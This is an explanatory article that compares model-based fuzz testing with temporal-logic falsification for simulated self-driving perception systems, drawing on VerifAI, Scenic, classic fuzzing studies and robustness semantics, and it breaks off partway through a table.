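# Model-based fuzz testing of perception components, and how it differs from temporal-logic falsification

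## What fuzzing and falsification test in a perception system

Model-based fuzz testing and temporal-logic falsification are two methods for finding failures in machines that act on sensor data, such as self-driving cars, drones and robots. Both repeatedly run the machine's software in simulated situations that a program picks. Model-based fuzzing draws varied situations at random from a formal description of the environment. Temporal-logic falsification starts from a written requirement, for example that a car always stays at least a metre from any obstacle, and searches for a situation in which the car violates it.

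The perception component is usually what makes such machines hard to test. This software turns data from a camera, a lidar (a laser range-finder) or another sensor into a classification, a detection or an estimate of state, such as "a cone is 12 metres ahead". Today it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers fitted to example images, so a tester has no rules to read and check.

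### A car, some traffic cones and a simulator

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) includes a small example with all the relevant parts. A self-driving car approaches a disabled car and some traffic cones blocking the road. It follows its lane using ordinary line detection, and a neural network estimates the distance to the cones from the camera image. When the estimate drops below 15 metres, the controller (the software that steers and brakes) changes lanes, then resumes following the lane.

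This arrangement is a closed loop in which the network's estimate feeds the controller, the controller moves the car, and the car's movement changes the next camera image. An error in one image may therefore disappear in the next, or it may start a manoeuvre that cannot be undone later. In one simulated run, the network detected the disabled car, which was orange, instead of the cones. The controller began the lane change too early and completed only part of it, and the controlled car crashed.

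Testing the network by itself would require a formal statement of what it should do, and nobody knows how to write one. The requirement on a sorting program fits on one line, but a formula that picked out exactly the arrangements of pixels that contain a traffic cone would already be a perfect cone detector. Dreossi and colleagues call writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and they instead require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason for placing requirements on the whole system. A rule against hitting pedestrians concerns both the vehicle and the people around it, so a tester has to examine the two together.

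The tester then treats the simulator, with the car's software running in it, as a black box. The tester supplies a situation and gets back a record of what happened over time (the trace), without looking at anything in between. Corso and colleagues call any system a black box if its workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. Analysts can prove some properties of a small neural network directly from its weights, but this is generally infeasible for networks with millions or billions of parameters.

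The tester chooses which quantities the search varies. A colour image of one million pixels contains three million numbers, and nearly every random setting of them produces static. Dreossi and colleagues instead vary a short list of meaningful quantities: the position and orientation of each object, the colour of the disabled car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car under test. Quantities of this kind make up the semantic feature space. One test is a point in that space together with the simulation it produces, and the simulator turns the point into images. The space is small enough to search, and an engineer can act on a result like "orange car behind the cones" more easily than on three million pixel values. However, the search varies only what is on the list, so if the list omits low sun or a dirty lens, no number of tests will reveal a failure that depends on it.

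### Fuzzing in ordinary software

Fuzzing grew out of an accident that Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them had logged in from home on a stormy night, and rain on the telephone line was putting stray characters into the commands, which crashed basic Unix programs. According to a University of Wisconsin page, Miller assigned a systematic version of the experiment as a project for a graduate class in autumn 1988. The study appeared in a journal in 1990.

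A program named fuzz printed streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and scripts fed them to 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix. Depending on the version, 24 to 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung, including the two most popular text editors, vi and emacs. Loops that ran past the end of an array were one of the most common causes. After each run, a script looked for the file that Unix leaves behind when a program crashes. Miller and colleagues counted a crash or an endless loop as a failure and anything else as a success, so a sorting utility that put every line in the wrong order would have passed.

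Many programs immediately reject purely random characters, so later fuzzers start from valid inputs, called seeds, and mutate them by flipping a bit, dropping a character or shuffling some bytes. Many of these fuzzers also record which branches of the program each input runs through, and keep the inputs that reach new code for further mutation. The share of code reached is the oldest form of coverage, a word testers now use for any measure of how much of some space their tests have reached.

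Mutation does poorly where the input format is strict. Godefroid, Kieżun and Levin (2008), in *Grammar-based Whitebox Fuzzing*, tested the JavaScript interpreter of Internet Explorer 7. Its lexer cuts a script into tokens (words and symbols), its parser checks that the tokens form legal sentences, and its code generator works on whatever the parser accepts. In a two-hour run, only 17.6 per cent of the scripts from a mutation tool reached the code generator. The figure was 72.2 per cent for scripts drawn at random from the JavaScript grammar, the formal rules that fix which sequences of tokens are legal.

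Their own method used both the grammar and the interpreter's execution. It ran a script, recorded the condition met at each branch, reversed one condition, and solved for a new script that would take the other branch and still obey the grammar. For example, the fourth token of the empty function `function f(){ }` is a closing bracket. If that token must be something else, the grammar allows only a parameter name, so the solver produces `function f(id){ }`. Over two hours, this method covered 81.5 per cent of the code generator's instructions, compared with 61.2 per cent for random drawing from the grammar and 52.1 per cent for mutation, and it needed less than a third as many scripts as either.

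The grammar had problems that apply to any method that draws tests from a description. Random generation from the grammar reached the deepest stage far more often than mutation did, but it covered slightly less of the interpreter as a whole (11.9 per cent against 14.2). A grammar also excludes, by design, the malformed scripts that the lexer and parser have to handle. This one was also a little too permissive, since it allowed, for instance, a `break` statement outside any loop. This small inaccuracy mattered more as scripts grew longer. All of the random six-token scripts reached the code generator, but only 1 per cent of those with 100 tokens did, and none of those with 150 did.

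### What the word "model" refers to

Godefroid and colleagues class generating inputs from a grammar as an example of model-based testing. The grammar is a model of the inputs and doesn't describe how the interpreter works. "Model-based fuzzing" uses "model" in the same sense. The phrase is easy to misread because machine-learning researchers also call a trained neural network a model, and here the network is what is being tested.

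The model in the traffic-cone example is an environment model, which describes the situations that are allowed and how likely each one is. It specifies where the cones may stand, which way the disabled car may face, and how probable each colour is. Dreossi and colleagues write theirs in Scenic, a programming language for scenes, and feed it to their toolkit VerifAI. They cite the grammar work on JavaScript as the precedent from software engineering.

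The term "fuzzing" covers much more than model-based fuzzing. *FuzzSense* (2025), a proposal for combining several fuzzers in one framework, lists fuzzers of driving software that start from sensor data, vehicle motion data, or scenario and simulator settings. Some deliberately feed the software invalid input, much as Miller did with random characters. Model-based fuzzing varies the scenario but keeps it plausible, so that a failure can be attributed to the car rather than to an unrealistic test.

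### Why a network gives no sign of failure

In software fuzzing, a crash is still the usual sign of a bug. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, read the source code of 1,068 test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. They found that 63.9 per cent relied on crashes alone. Only 18.9 per cent checked whether the library under test computed correct results. For example, one program for a compression library calculates the same checksum in two ways and stops if the results differ. Relying on crashes is popular because the operating system reports them whatever the program does, so detecting them takes no extra work.

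A neural network gives no such signal when it is wrong. It computes an output for any image, and an estimate of 40 metres is an equally normal result whether the cones stand at 40 metres or at 12. The verdict on that output has to come from outside the network. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), which fuzzes image classifiers, uses the label of the original picture. It applies fog, rain, blur or a change of brightness to pictures that the network classifies correctly, and counts a failure when the network gets the altered picture wrong. In a closed-loop simulation, the verdict can come from what happens to the car. The program that reads the trace and determines whether the requirement held is called the monitor, or the oracle in software testing. Neither fuzzing nor falsification can report failures without one.

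### Falsification and proof

Let *x* be everything the tester may vary during a run, *f*(*x*) the trace that the simulator produces from it, and ψ the set of traces that satisfy the requirement. Corso and colleagues define falsification as the search for an *x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ, which is called a counterexample. Formal verification tries to prove that *f*(*x*) ∈ ψ for every permitted *x*.

One counterexample proves that the system can fail, but even a million runs without one do not rule out a failure on the next. Miller and colleagues, who tested programs with random characters, acknowledged that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in a given program. Formal verification would settle whether the system can fail, but it often scales badly because it has to account for every possible execution. Corso and colleagues judge that black-box testing is often the only feasible option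 for large, complex systems.

Finite simulations cannot refute every kind of requirement. "The car never touches a cone" is a safety property, and one trace with a collision refutes it. "The car eventually gets past the cones" is a liveness property, which no finite trace can refute because the car might have got past just after the recording stopped. Adding a deadline solves this in practice, since a trace can show that the car did not get past the cones within, say, 100 seconds.

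### The loop that both methods share

Fuzzing and falsification repeat the same loop. A program picks a point in the semantic feature space, such as an orange car turned ten degrees to the road with three cones in front of it. The simulator builds the scene and runs it forward in small steps. At each step, it renders a camera image, the network estimates the distance, the controller returns a command, and the simulator moves the car. The monitor reads the finished trace and returns a verdict or a score, and the program picks another point.

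The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next test. Model-based fuzzing in its plain form uses a passive sampler, which draws each test from the environment model without using earlier results. Falsification usually uses an active sampler, which chooses the next test based on earlier results. Its monitor returns a robustness value, a number that falls as the car comes closer to breaking the requirement, and the search looks for tests that lower this value. Falsification can also use passive sampling, though. Dreossi and colleagues found that Halton sequences, which spread points evenly over a space regardless of test results, were effective for falsification too.

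How testers choose which cases to run matters so much because they can't try everything. If another driver can do one of ten things at each of twenty moments, there are 10²⁰ possible runs, even without varying details such as the colour of a car.

### Two differences

*Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents CPSFuzz, a fuzzer for simulated racing cars, and describes two primary differences between fuzzing and falsification. First, falsification tools need the requirement as a formula in a formal logic, typically signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities change over time. Fuzzing needs only a failure model, which is any condition that marks a run as an error, such as the simulator's own collision flag in the racing-car tests. Second, falsification aims to produce a trace that violates the requirement, while fuzzing aims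 to produce a varied set of inputs that make the system fail, so its success depends on coverage as well as the number of failures.

The point about formulas is the weaker of the two. "Never collide" is a one-line formula, and VerifAI accepts ordinary program code instead of a formula for falsification. Corso and colleagues also describe searches that use a simple measure, such as the closest distance between two vehicles. A formula does remove ambiguity, and a program can compute a score from it automatically, which is more useful when the requirement specifies the order or timing of events than when it is just "do not crash".

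Researchers outside fuzzing also make this point about goals. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods because they tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, without exploring others. On the road with the cones, a search that has found the orange car may keep returning the same car a few centimetres to the left. That one failure is enough for an engineer to decide against shipping the software, but an engineer who has to repair the network also needs the failures that have nothing to do with orange. Fuzzing and falsification differ more in aim and habit than in mathematics, because the definition of falsification doesn't require a tester to stop at the first counterexample. Corso and colleagues mention that a tester can add a term for coverage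 to the score that guides the search.

Many researchers use both methods. VerifAI supports both, and its developers falsified the traffic-cone controller and then fuzzed variations on a real accident at an intersection. People disagree about which method to rely on for which purpose, and therefore about how to use a limited number of simulations.

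## Model-based fuzzing: sampling from a description of the environment

In model-based fuzzing, a tester describes the environment, and a program generates as many tests from that description as the budget allows. This is useful because few engineers can state in temporal logic how a car should behave in every situation, but many can describe the situations, such as one to four cars, each facing within ten degrees of the direction of the road, at any hour and in any weather. Testers do not have to agree on a formula first, and they can later use the recorded runs to answer questions they had not thought of when they ran the simulator.

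Tests drawn from a description also stay plausible. In an example from *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018), a program without such a description places 12 cars uniformly at random, so some face sideways or backwards and some occupy the same space.

Defenders of model-based fuzzing argue mainly that sampling shows how a system behaves across a stated range of situations. One counterexample shows that a car can fail in the rain, while a thousand draws from a description of rainy nights and a thousand from sunny afternoons show how much worse the car performs in the rain, and on which tasks. Rainy nights are no harder to generate than sunny afternoons, however rarely they occur. Fremont and colleagues treat the description as a kind of specification, because it sets out the conditions under which the designers expect the system to work with high probability.

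### How VerifAI organises a test

According to Dreossi and colleagues, VerifAI, the toolkit behind the traffic-cone example, needs a simulator and three inputs from its user: the system under test, a probabilistic model of its environment, and a property to check. The system includes the controller, the perception component and a model of how the vehicle moves, and its code can be anything the simulator can run. The property can be a formula in metric temporal logic (a logic for requirements with time limits), a numerical objective or an ordinary Python function.

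The toolkit has four modules. The first defines the semantic feature space, either as a list of ranges and finite sets or as a program in Scenic. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* gives an example of the list form, in which a driver's reaction time can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.0 and three ranges define the broken car's possible colours. A Scenic program can also specify probabilities and constraints. The second module searches the space for points to test, and the third monitors the simulation and scores the trace the simulator returns. The fourth records the tests that violated the property in an error table, for later diagnosis and retraining.

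Dreossi and colleagues define falsification as testing that returns counterexamples, and fuzz testing as testing that returns traces sampled from the distribution of behaviours that the environment model induces. The environment model gives a probability distribution *P* over the points *x* of the feature space. The fuzzer draws *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ independently from *P* and returns the traces *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ), where *f* is the simulator with the car's software running in it. The fuzzer doesn't use the property, so it returns every run, whether the car behaves perfectly or crashes. The documentation therefore lists the monitor as optional for passive samplers, though without one somebody still has to decide which traces are failures.

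### Describing a scene in Scenic

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. Some values in a Scenic program are random, so each run produces a different scene, and the program as a whole defines a probability distribution over scenes. These four lines, adapted from Fremont and colleagues to the current syntax, describe a badly parked car:

```
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
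tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5, facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

The first line creates the ego, which is Scenic's name for the car whose camera takes the picture. The line gives no position, so Scenic uses its defaults for cars and places the ego at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. The second line picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from the ego. The third draws an angle between 10 and 20 degrees and makes it positive or negative with equal probability. The fourth puts a second car half a metre out from the kerb and turns it by that angle.

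The program contains no coordinates, because it places each object relative to something else. "Half a metre from the kerb" describes the position of the car's edge, but the simulator needs the position of its centre. That depends on the car's width, which depends on the model, which is random. Scenic works out these dependencies and evaluates them in a workable order. In an ordinary language, the programmer would have to sample the model first, look up its width and do the geometry by hand, then repeat this for every other way of placing a car.

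Scenic draws a random value once and reuses it wherever its name appears. If a program draws *x* between 0 and 1 and uses it for both coordinates of a point, the points all fall on the diagonal of the unit square. Similarly, a program that draws one small deviation from the road's direction and uses it for four cars will always tilt all four by the same angle. Scenic has a function for drawing a new value, but a tester who forgets to use it will get a narrower set of tests without an error message.

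Probabilities can be based on data or chosen for convenience. For a version built on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, Fremont and colleagues based car colours on real-world statistics, but made the 13 car models they used from the game equally likely and the default position uniform over the road. Time of day and weather are global parameters, and the tester can give them any distribution.

The tester can also state constraints. By default, objects must lie inside the workspace, must not overlap and must be visible to the ego. Each additional constraint takes one line. CARLA, an open driving simulator, has a guide to Scenic that uses `require (distance to intersection) > 80` to keep a scene more than 80 metres from any junction. Scenic enforces a soft constraint such as `require[0.5]` in only half of the scenes. If a fifth of the unconstrained scenes already meet the condition, it holds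 in 60 per cent of the output, which is all of the enforced half plus a fifth of the other half.

The first version of the language described only still scenes. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added behaviours, so the badly parked car can pull out as the ego approaches. A behaviour might make a car follow its lane and brake hard whenever something in the lane comes within ten metres. They also describe programs ranging from "a car on the road" to a car at exact coordinates. A tester can start with a general program and add constraints, or start with one known failure and add noise.

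### How the program becomes a test

Scenic generates scenes from a program by rejection sampling. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, it first decides which soft constraints will apply to the scene. It then draws a value for every random quantity and checks all the constraints. If any constraint fails, it discards the scene and draws again. The method is crude, but it works with any constraint that a program can check, and the accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution the program defines.

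Suppose two cars, treated as points, are placed uniformly and independently on a straight lane 100 metres long, and a constraint requires a gap of at least 5 metres between them. Every possible scene is a point in a square with sides of 100, with one car's position on each axis. The scenes that satisfy the constraint fill two triangles in opposite corners, which fit together into a square with sides of 95. The constraint therefore accepts 0.95² = 90.25 per cent of draws and rejects the rest.

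Suppose the tester wants dense traffic, with a gap of 5 to 8 metres. Gaps above 5 metres account for 90.25 per cent of draws and gaps above 8 metres for 0.92² = 84.64 per cent. That leaves 90.25 − 84.64 = 5.61 per cent, so Scenic needs about 18 draws per test. The extra draws still add little time, because Scenic does all the rejecting before the simulator starts. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed several hundred draws at most, which took a few seconds.

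Sampling can fail when a constraint is very narrow. Requiring a gap between 5 and 5.01 metres, for example, would accept about one draw in 5,300. VerifAI's Scenic sampler stops after 2,000 draws by default, according to VerifAI's *Search Techniques*, so it would find no valid scene about two times in three. If no scene could satisfy the constraint, a sampler without a limit would run forever.

Relative placement often avoids the problem. If the program puts the first car anywhere on the lane and the second 5 to 8 metres ahead of it, Scenic rejects only the scenes where the second car runs off the end. The acceptance rate rises from 5.61 to 93.5 per cent, and the distribution of accepted scenes stays the same, except that the program now fixes which car is in front. Before sampling, Scenic also removes some regions where no valid position exists. For instance, a car that must lie wholly on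 the road can't have its centre closer to the edge than half its width, so Scenic excludes that strip. Fremont and colleagues report that such pruning could cut the number of samples needed by a factor of three or more.

A constraint on one property of a scene can unintentionally change the distribution of another. In the dense-traffic example, the tester's rule about gaps between cars also affects where the cars are likely to be. A car in the middle of the lane has room for a neighbour in front or behind, while a car at the very end has room on one side only. Accepted scenes are therefore half as likely, per metre of lane, to have a car at the very end as in the middle.

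### Spreading tests evenly

Scenic's random draws are one kind of passive sampling. VerifAI also offers Halton sequences, which are deterministic. Writing *n* in binary, reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point gives the *n*th term in base 2. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, so the sixth term is 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. A second feature uses the same method in base 3, so that the two features don't vary together.

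| *n* | in base 2 | first feature | in base 3 | second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 |

If the first feature is a position on the 100-metre lane, the tests start at 50, 25, 75 and 12.5 metres, and each new one falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. The first eight tests include exactly one in each eighth of the lane. Eight independent random draws leave nearly three of the eighths empty on average.

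An even spread is useful for finding where in a range the failures lie, but it isn't a realistic sample. Suppose that on real roads the car in front is less than 10 metres away 2 per cent of the time, and that the tester lets this distance vary from 0 to 100 metres. With a Halton sequence, 10 per cent of the tests have distances under 10 metres, five times the real share, so the proportion of tests that fail does not estimate how often the car would fail in traffic. A Halton sequence also covers the whole box of ranges, including combinations that break the constraints. In the earlier example, it would place the two cars less than 5 metres apart in nearly a tenth of the tests.

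The 2019 VerifAI paper classifies simulated annealing as a passive sampler, but the VerifAI documentation classifies it as active. It is active by the usual definition, because it uses the score of the last test to choose the next one.

### Variations on a collision in Tempe

Dreossi and colleagues base their fuzzing example on a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving car was going straight through an intersection when a human driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The Scenic program in the example recreates this scene and varies the initial positions and orientations of the self-driving car, the turning car and the stationary cars. The turning car then tries to follow an ideal left-turn path calculated from map data.

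They used the variations to test a possible remedy, a "smart intersection" that warns the self-driving car when another car is about to turn across its path. The self-driving car makes an emergency stop if it receives the warning and otherwise keeps a constant speed. A number in the code sets when the warning is sent. Zero means the moment the turning car enters the intersection, positive values mean earlier, and negative values mean later. The tester can run the sampled scenes at different settings to see how early the warning must be sent to prevent the collisions.

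This question covers a whole range of situations, so one counterexample would hardly help to answer it. The tester already knows that a late warning will fail in some arrangement of the cars, and needs to learn how the failure rate falls as the warning comes earlier.

Nothing steers the choice of tests in this example. VerifAI normally gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfied the property and negative if it didn't. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, the developers set the value to infinity for this example because it has no practical relevance when the aim is only to generate scenarios. An infinite value can never fall below the threshold for a violation, so the falsifier would not flag even a head-on crash, and the tester has to find collisions in the recordings.

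The example is weak evidence for the method. Dreossi and colleagues write that they could determine how much notice the car needs, but they don't report that figure or the number of crashes with and without the warning. The published script runs 20 simulations of about 16 seconds each by default, and readers would have to run it themselves to get an answer. The simulated cars respond to a message and a planned path, so the example also reveals little about perception.

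### Experiments on a car detector

Better evidence comes from Fremont and colleagues' own tests of SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in an image. They rendered scenes from Scenic programs in *Grand Theft Auto V* and measured the network's precision, the share of its boxes that match a real car, and its recall, the share of real cars that it finds. A box matches if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. The true boxes were known because the program had placed the cars, so the tests needed no formula.

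They trained the network on 4,000 images of one to four cars facing roughly along the road, then tested it on new images from the same programs. Precision was 83.1 per cent and recall 92.6. When they narrowed the programs to sunny noons, precision was 85.7 per cent and recall 94.3. On rainy midnights, precision fell to 72.8 per cent while recall stayed at 92.8. The network therefore found about as many of the cars as before, but drew many more boxes that matched no car. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown that a driver's assistant built on this network would be more likely to brake for a car that isn't there than to miss a real one.

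For a second experiment, they wrote a program for a case they expected to be hard, one car partly hiding another. They took 5,000 images from an existing data set, which other researchers had made by letting the game's own drivers roam and taking pictures at intervals. A network trained on these had a precision of 72.9 per cent on similar images and 62.8 per cent on overlapping cars. Replacing 250 of the 5,000 images with images of overlapping cars raised precision on overlapping cars to 68.9 per cent and left precision on the original kind of image at 73.1 per cent. These are averages over eight training runs, and the gain is uncertain because the spread was wide (plus or minus 6.1 points before the change and 3.2 after). The effect was bigger in a cleaner version of the experiment that used only Scenic images. Recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1 to 90.1 per cent when images of overlapping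 cars made up 30 per cent of the training set, with no loss on ordinary pairs of cars.

The third experiment started from an image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which the network had reported three cars. Fremont and colleagues wrote the scene as a program, let some features vary while holding the others fixed, and generated 150 images for each variant. Precision was 50.5 per cent when only the background changed, 62.8 per cent with small changes to the car's position, angle and colour, and 80.3 per cent when the car's model and colour changed. The last figure suggests that the network had trouble with that particular car, but the car's looks can't be the whole explanation, because precision was only 61.3 per cent when the model, colour and background all varied together. Further variants pointed to the car's closeness to the camera as a factor, and the model made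 little difference at close range.

They then replaced a tenth of the training set with images of close cars of any model. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent. The usual method of cropping, flipping and blurring copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7 per cent, probably because the network overfitted to that image. The description of the environment let the researchers generalise from the failure along meaningful dimensions such as distance, which blurring cannot do.

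The experiments are limited because all the training and test images came from a video game and the network was tested on single images, not in a closed loop. The game has no published map, so the researchers reconstructed the roads from a bird's-eye picture, which introduced errors. A sampler reproduces any errors in the description it samples from, so some cars appeared on pavements and central reservations. The researchers removed those images by hand.

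### Programs written by language models

Writing the description takes skill and time, and in much of the recent work on Scenic, researchers try to have language models write it. Scenic is still under development. Version 3 added three-dimensional geometry, precise shapes and requirements that extend over time, according to the project's list of changes, and PyPI (2026), the index of Python packages, shows new releases of both Scenic and VerifAI in May 2026.

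Descriptions of the environment are often based on crash reports or regulations. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) reviews several systems that turn such sources into programs, including one that converted reports filed with California's motor-vehicle department into Scenic programs, 90 per cent of them with correct syntax. In another study it reviews, 99.9 per cent of the programs from a small fine-tuned model compiled, but only 58.7 per cent produced a valid simulation. Bauerfeind and colleagues also released 146 pairs of descriptions and programs and compared how well 13 models wrote programs from descriptions. Eleven researchers in the field rated GPT-4o's programs highest, and a model small enough to run locally reached about 88 per cent of its score.

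*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test of 123 scenarios from American crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a driving benchmark. The system splits a description into the road layout, the ego vehicle's behaviour, the other objects and the conditions for starting and stopping. It then writes the code for each part in turn, using the earlier parts and similar examples from a library as context. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 76.42 per cent of the programs ran. Human evaluators compared the scenes from those programs with the descriptions and gave them an average score of 76.12 per cent. Multiplying the two gives an overall score of 58.17 per cent. The same model scored 11.03 per cent with an earlier method that assembles ready-made pieces of code, and it wrote no program that ran when the prompt contained no guidance.

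The programs that ran scored 90.65 per cent for getting the road right but only 58.16 per cent for the objects on it, a gap that the average conceals. The lower score is more worrying because the objects matter most in a crash scenario. A program that runs but shows a pedestrian crossing at the wrong moment is harder to catch than one that fails to run, and it produces a full set of plausible tests of the wrong scenario. Newer models will probably do better, but somebody still has to compare each program with the report it came from.

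Generating programs from a form gives more control. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes a generator that takes the name of a map, a manoeuvre for the ego vehicle, and a manoeuvre and relative position for every other vehicle. It returns a Scenic program with a valid range for every parameter. Users can't describe the scenario in free text, but this removes the risk of a language model misinterpreting a sentence.

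### What the description leaves out

Model-based fuzzing cannot test features that the tester left out of the environment description, such as a low sun or a dirty lens. Critics consider this a serious flaw because, in their view, the accidents that matter are the ones nobody imagined. Falsification has the same limitation because it searches the same feature space.

The objection is weaker against combinations and consequences, because the tester has to think of the right quantities to vary but not of how they will cause failures. Fremont and colleagues found a car that looks like three cars without looking for it, among images from a program that specified little more than a car on a road. Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe a similar surprise with a network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. They varied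 the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the starting position, and found that some of the failures depended on the time of day because of the aircraft's own shadow, which was not among the quantities they had chosen to vary.

Defenders can also draw on other people's experience, which is the better reason for giving crash reports and regulations to language models. The VerifAI examples include the Tempe collision because it happened, and nobody had to invent two lanes of stopped cars. But crash reports are biased toward what has already gone wrong, mostly with human drivers, and a camera-based network may fail in ways that no human driver does. For that reason, Fremont and colleagues suggest that a tester with no particular condition in mind should write a very general scenario covering all the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate, and search it for violations. Most draws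 from such a broad scenario will be ordinary scenes that the system handles without trouble.

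## Temporal-logic falsification: searching for a violated requirement

A tester who draws scenes at random from a broad description spends most of the simulations on runs in which nothing goes wrong. This matters more when failures are rarer. In one of Dreossi and colleagues' experiments, a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart failed in 38 of 1,000 randomly sampled configurations, so random draws would find a first failure after about 26 runs on average. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, report that a detailed driving simulation can take a minute or more. At a minute per run, if only one run in 100,000 failed, random draws would take about ten weeks on average to find a failure.

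Falsification scores each run by how close it came to violating the requirement and uses the scores to choose later tests, so that more of the computationally demanding simulations are spent on tests that seem close to a violation. Before the first simulation, the tester also has to state exactly what the car must do as a temporal-logic formula, which leaves little room to argue afterwards about whether a run was a failure. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the same test again and applying the formula to the trace, without trusting the search that found it. This check works only if the simulator produces the same trace every time, as Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) assume in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

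A search that finds no violation still returns the run that came closest to one. Abbas and colleagues consider that run useful even for a system already proved correct, because it shows the designer where the safety margin is small.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Ordinary logic joins statements with "and", "or" and "not". Temporal logic adds operators for time, and metric temporal logic attaches time limits to those operators. Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to inequalities about changing quantities, such as distance and speed.

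The formula always[0,10] (distance > 2) requires the distance to stay above 2 metres for the next 10 seconds, and eventually[0,100] (past the cones) requires the car to be past the cones at some moment in the next 100 seconds. The third operator, "until", specifies the order of events. For example, (speed < 30) until[0,20] (past the last cone) requires the car to pass the last cone within 20 seconds and to stay below 30 km/h until it does.

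Formulas can contain other formulas. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, by Fainekos and Pappas (2009), opens with a requirement that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. A rule for the car with the same structure is that whenever it comes within 15 metres of the cones, it must start changing lanes within 2 seconds. The closest distance between car and cones is enough to check "never collide", but not a rule like this.

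### From a verdict to a margin

A plain verdict gives a search nothing to follow. A run in which the car passes the cones at 2.1 metres and one in which it passes at 40 metres both satisfy the requirement, although the first nearly failed. Fainekos and Pappas therefore defined a number for every formula of metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated it for signal temporal logic. This is the robustness value, written ρ. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards, using one rule for each operator:

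| Formula | Robustness value at time *t* |
|---|---|
| *h* ≥ 0, for a measured quantity *h* | *h*(*t*) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, *t*) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, *t*) and ρ(ψ, *t*) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, *t*) and ρ(ψ, *t*) |
| always[*a*,*b*] φ | the smallest value of φ between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b* |
| eventually[*a*,*b*] φ | the largest value of φ between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b* |
| φ until[*a*,*b*] ψ | for each moment *t*′ between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, *t*′) and the smallest value of φ from *t* up to *t*′; then take the largest result |

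For always[0,10] (distance > 2), the measured quantity *h* is the distance in metres minus 2. The run's score is the smallest value of *h* in those 10 seconds, so only the car's closest approach affects it. A run with a closest approach of 3.1 metres scores +1.1, and a run with a closest approach of 1.6 metres scores −0.4 and is a counterexample.

Scoring "until" takes one more step. Suppose that after 12 seconds the car is half a metre past the last cone and has stayed at least 3 km/h below the limit, which gives 0.5. After 14 seconds it is 6 metres past and has stayed at least 2 km/h below the limit, which gives 2. After 16 seconds it is 12 metres past but has exceeded the limit by 4 km/h, which gives −4. If no other moment gives a higher value, the run scores 2, because the formula needs only one suitable moment.

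Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a trace scores +1.1, every trace that stays within 1.1 of it at all times also satisfies the formula. They use this to account for what happens between a simulator's time steps. If the simulator records the distance every 0.1 seconds and the distance can't change faster than 10 metres per second, the true distance is never more than half a metre from the nearest recorded one. A score of +1.1 then shows that the car kept the required distance even between steps, but a score of +0.3 does not.

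For some formulas, the computed value understates the real margin. Every trace satisfies the formula always (*x* ≥ 0 or *x* ≤ 0), yet a trace that stays at zero scores 0, as if the slightest disturbance could violate the formula. Fainekos and Pappas showed that the value is exact for satisfied formulas built only from "and" and "always", which covers many simple safety rules.

The value also measures margins in space, not in time. Suppose a warning must sound within 3 seconds. A warning that starts after 2.99 seconds scores as high as an equally loud one that starts after half a second, although a tiny extra delay would make the first one fail. Donzé and Maler defined a separate value that measures how far events could shift earlier or later without changing the verdict.

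### Two requirements in different units

The rule for "and" causes trouble when the two parts measure different things. Suppose the car must stay more than 2 metres from the cones and below 50 km/h throughout the 10 seconds. In both of these runs it comes within 3.1 metres of the cones, but its top speed differs:

| Top speed | Distance margin | Speed margin | Value with speed in km/h | Value with speed in m/s |
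|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.1 m | 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
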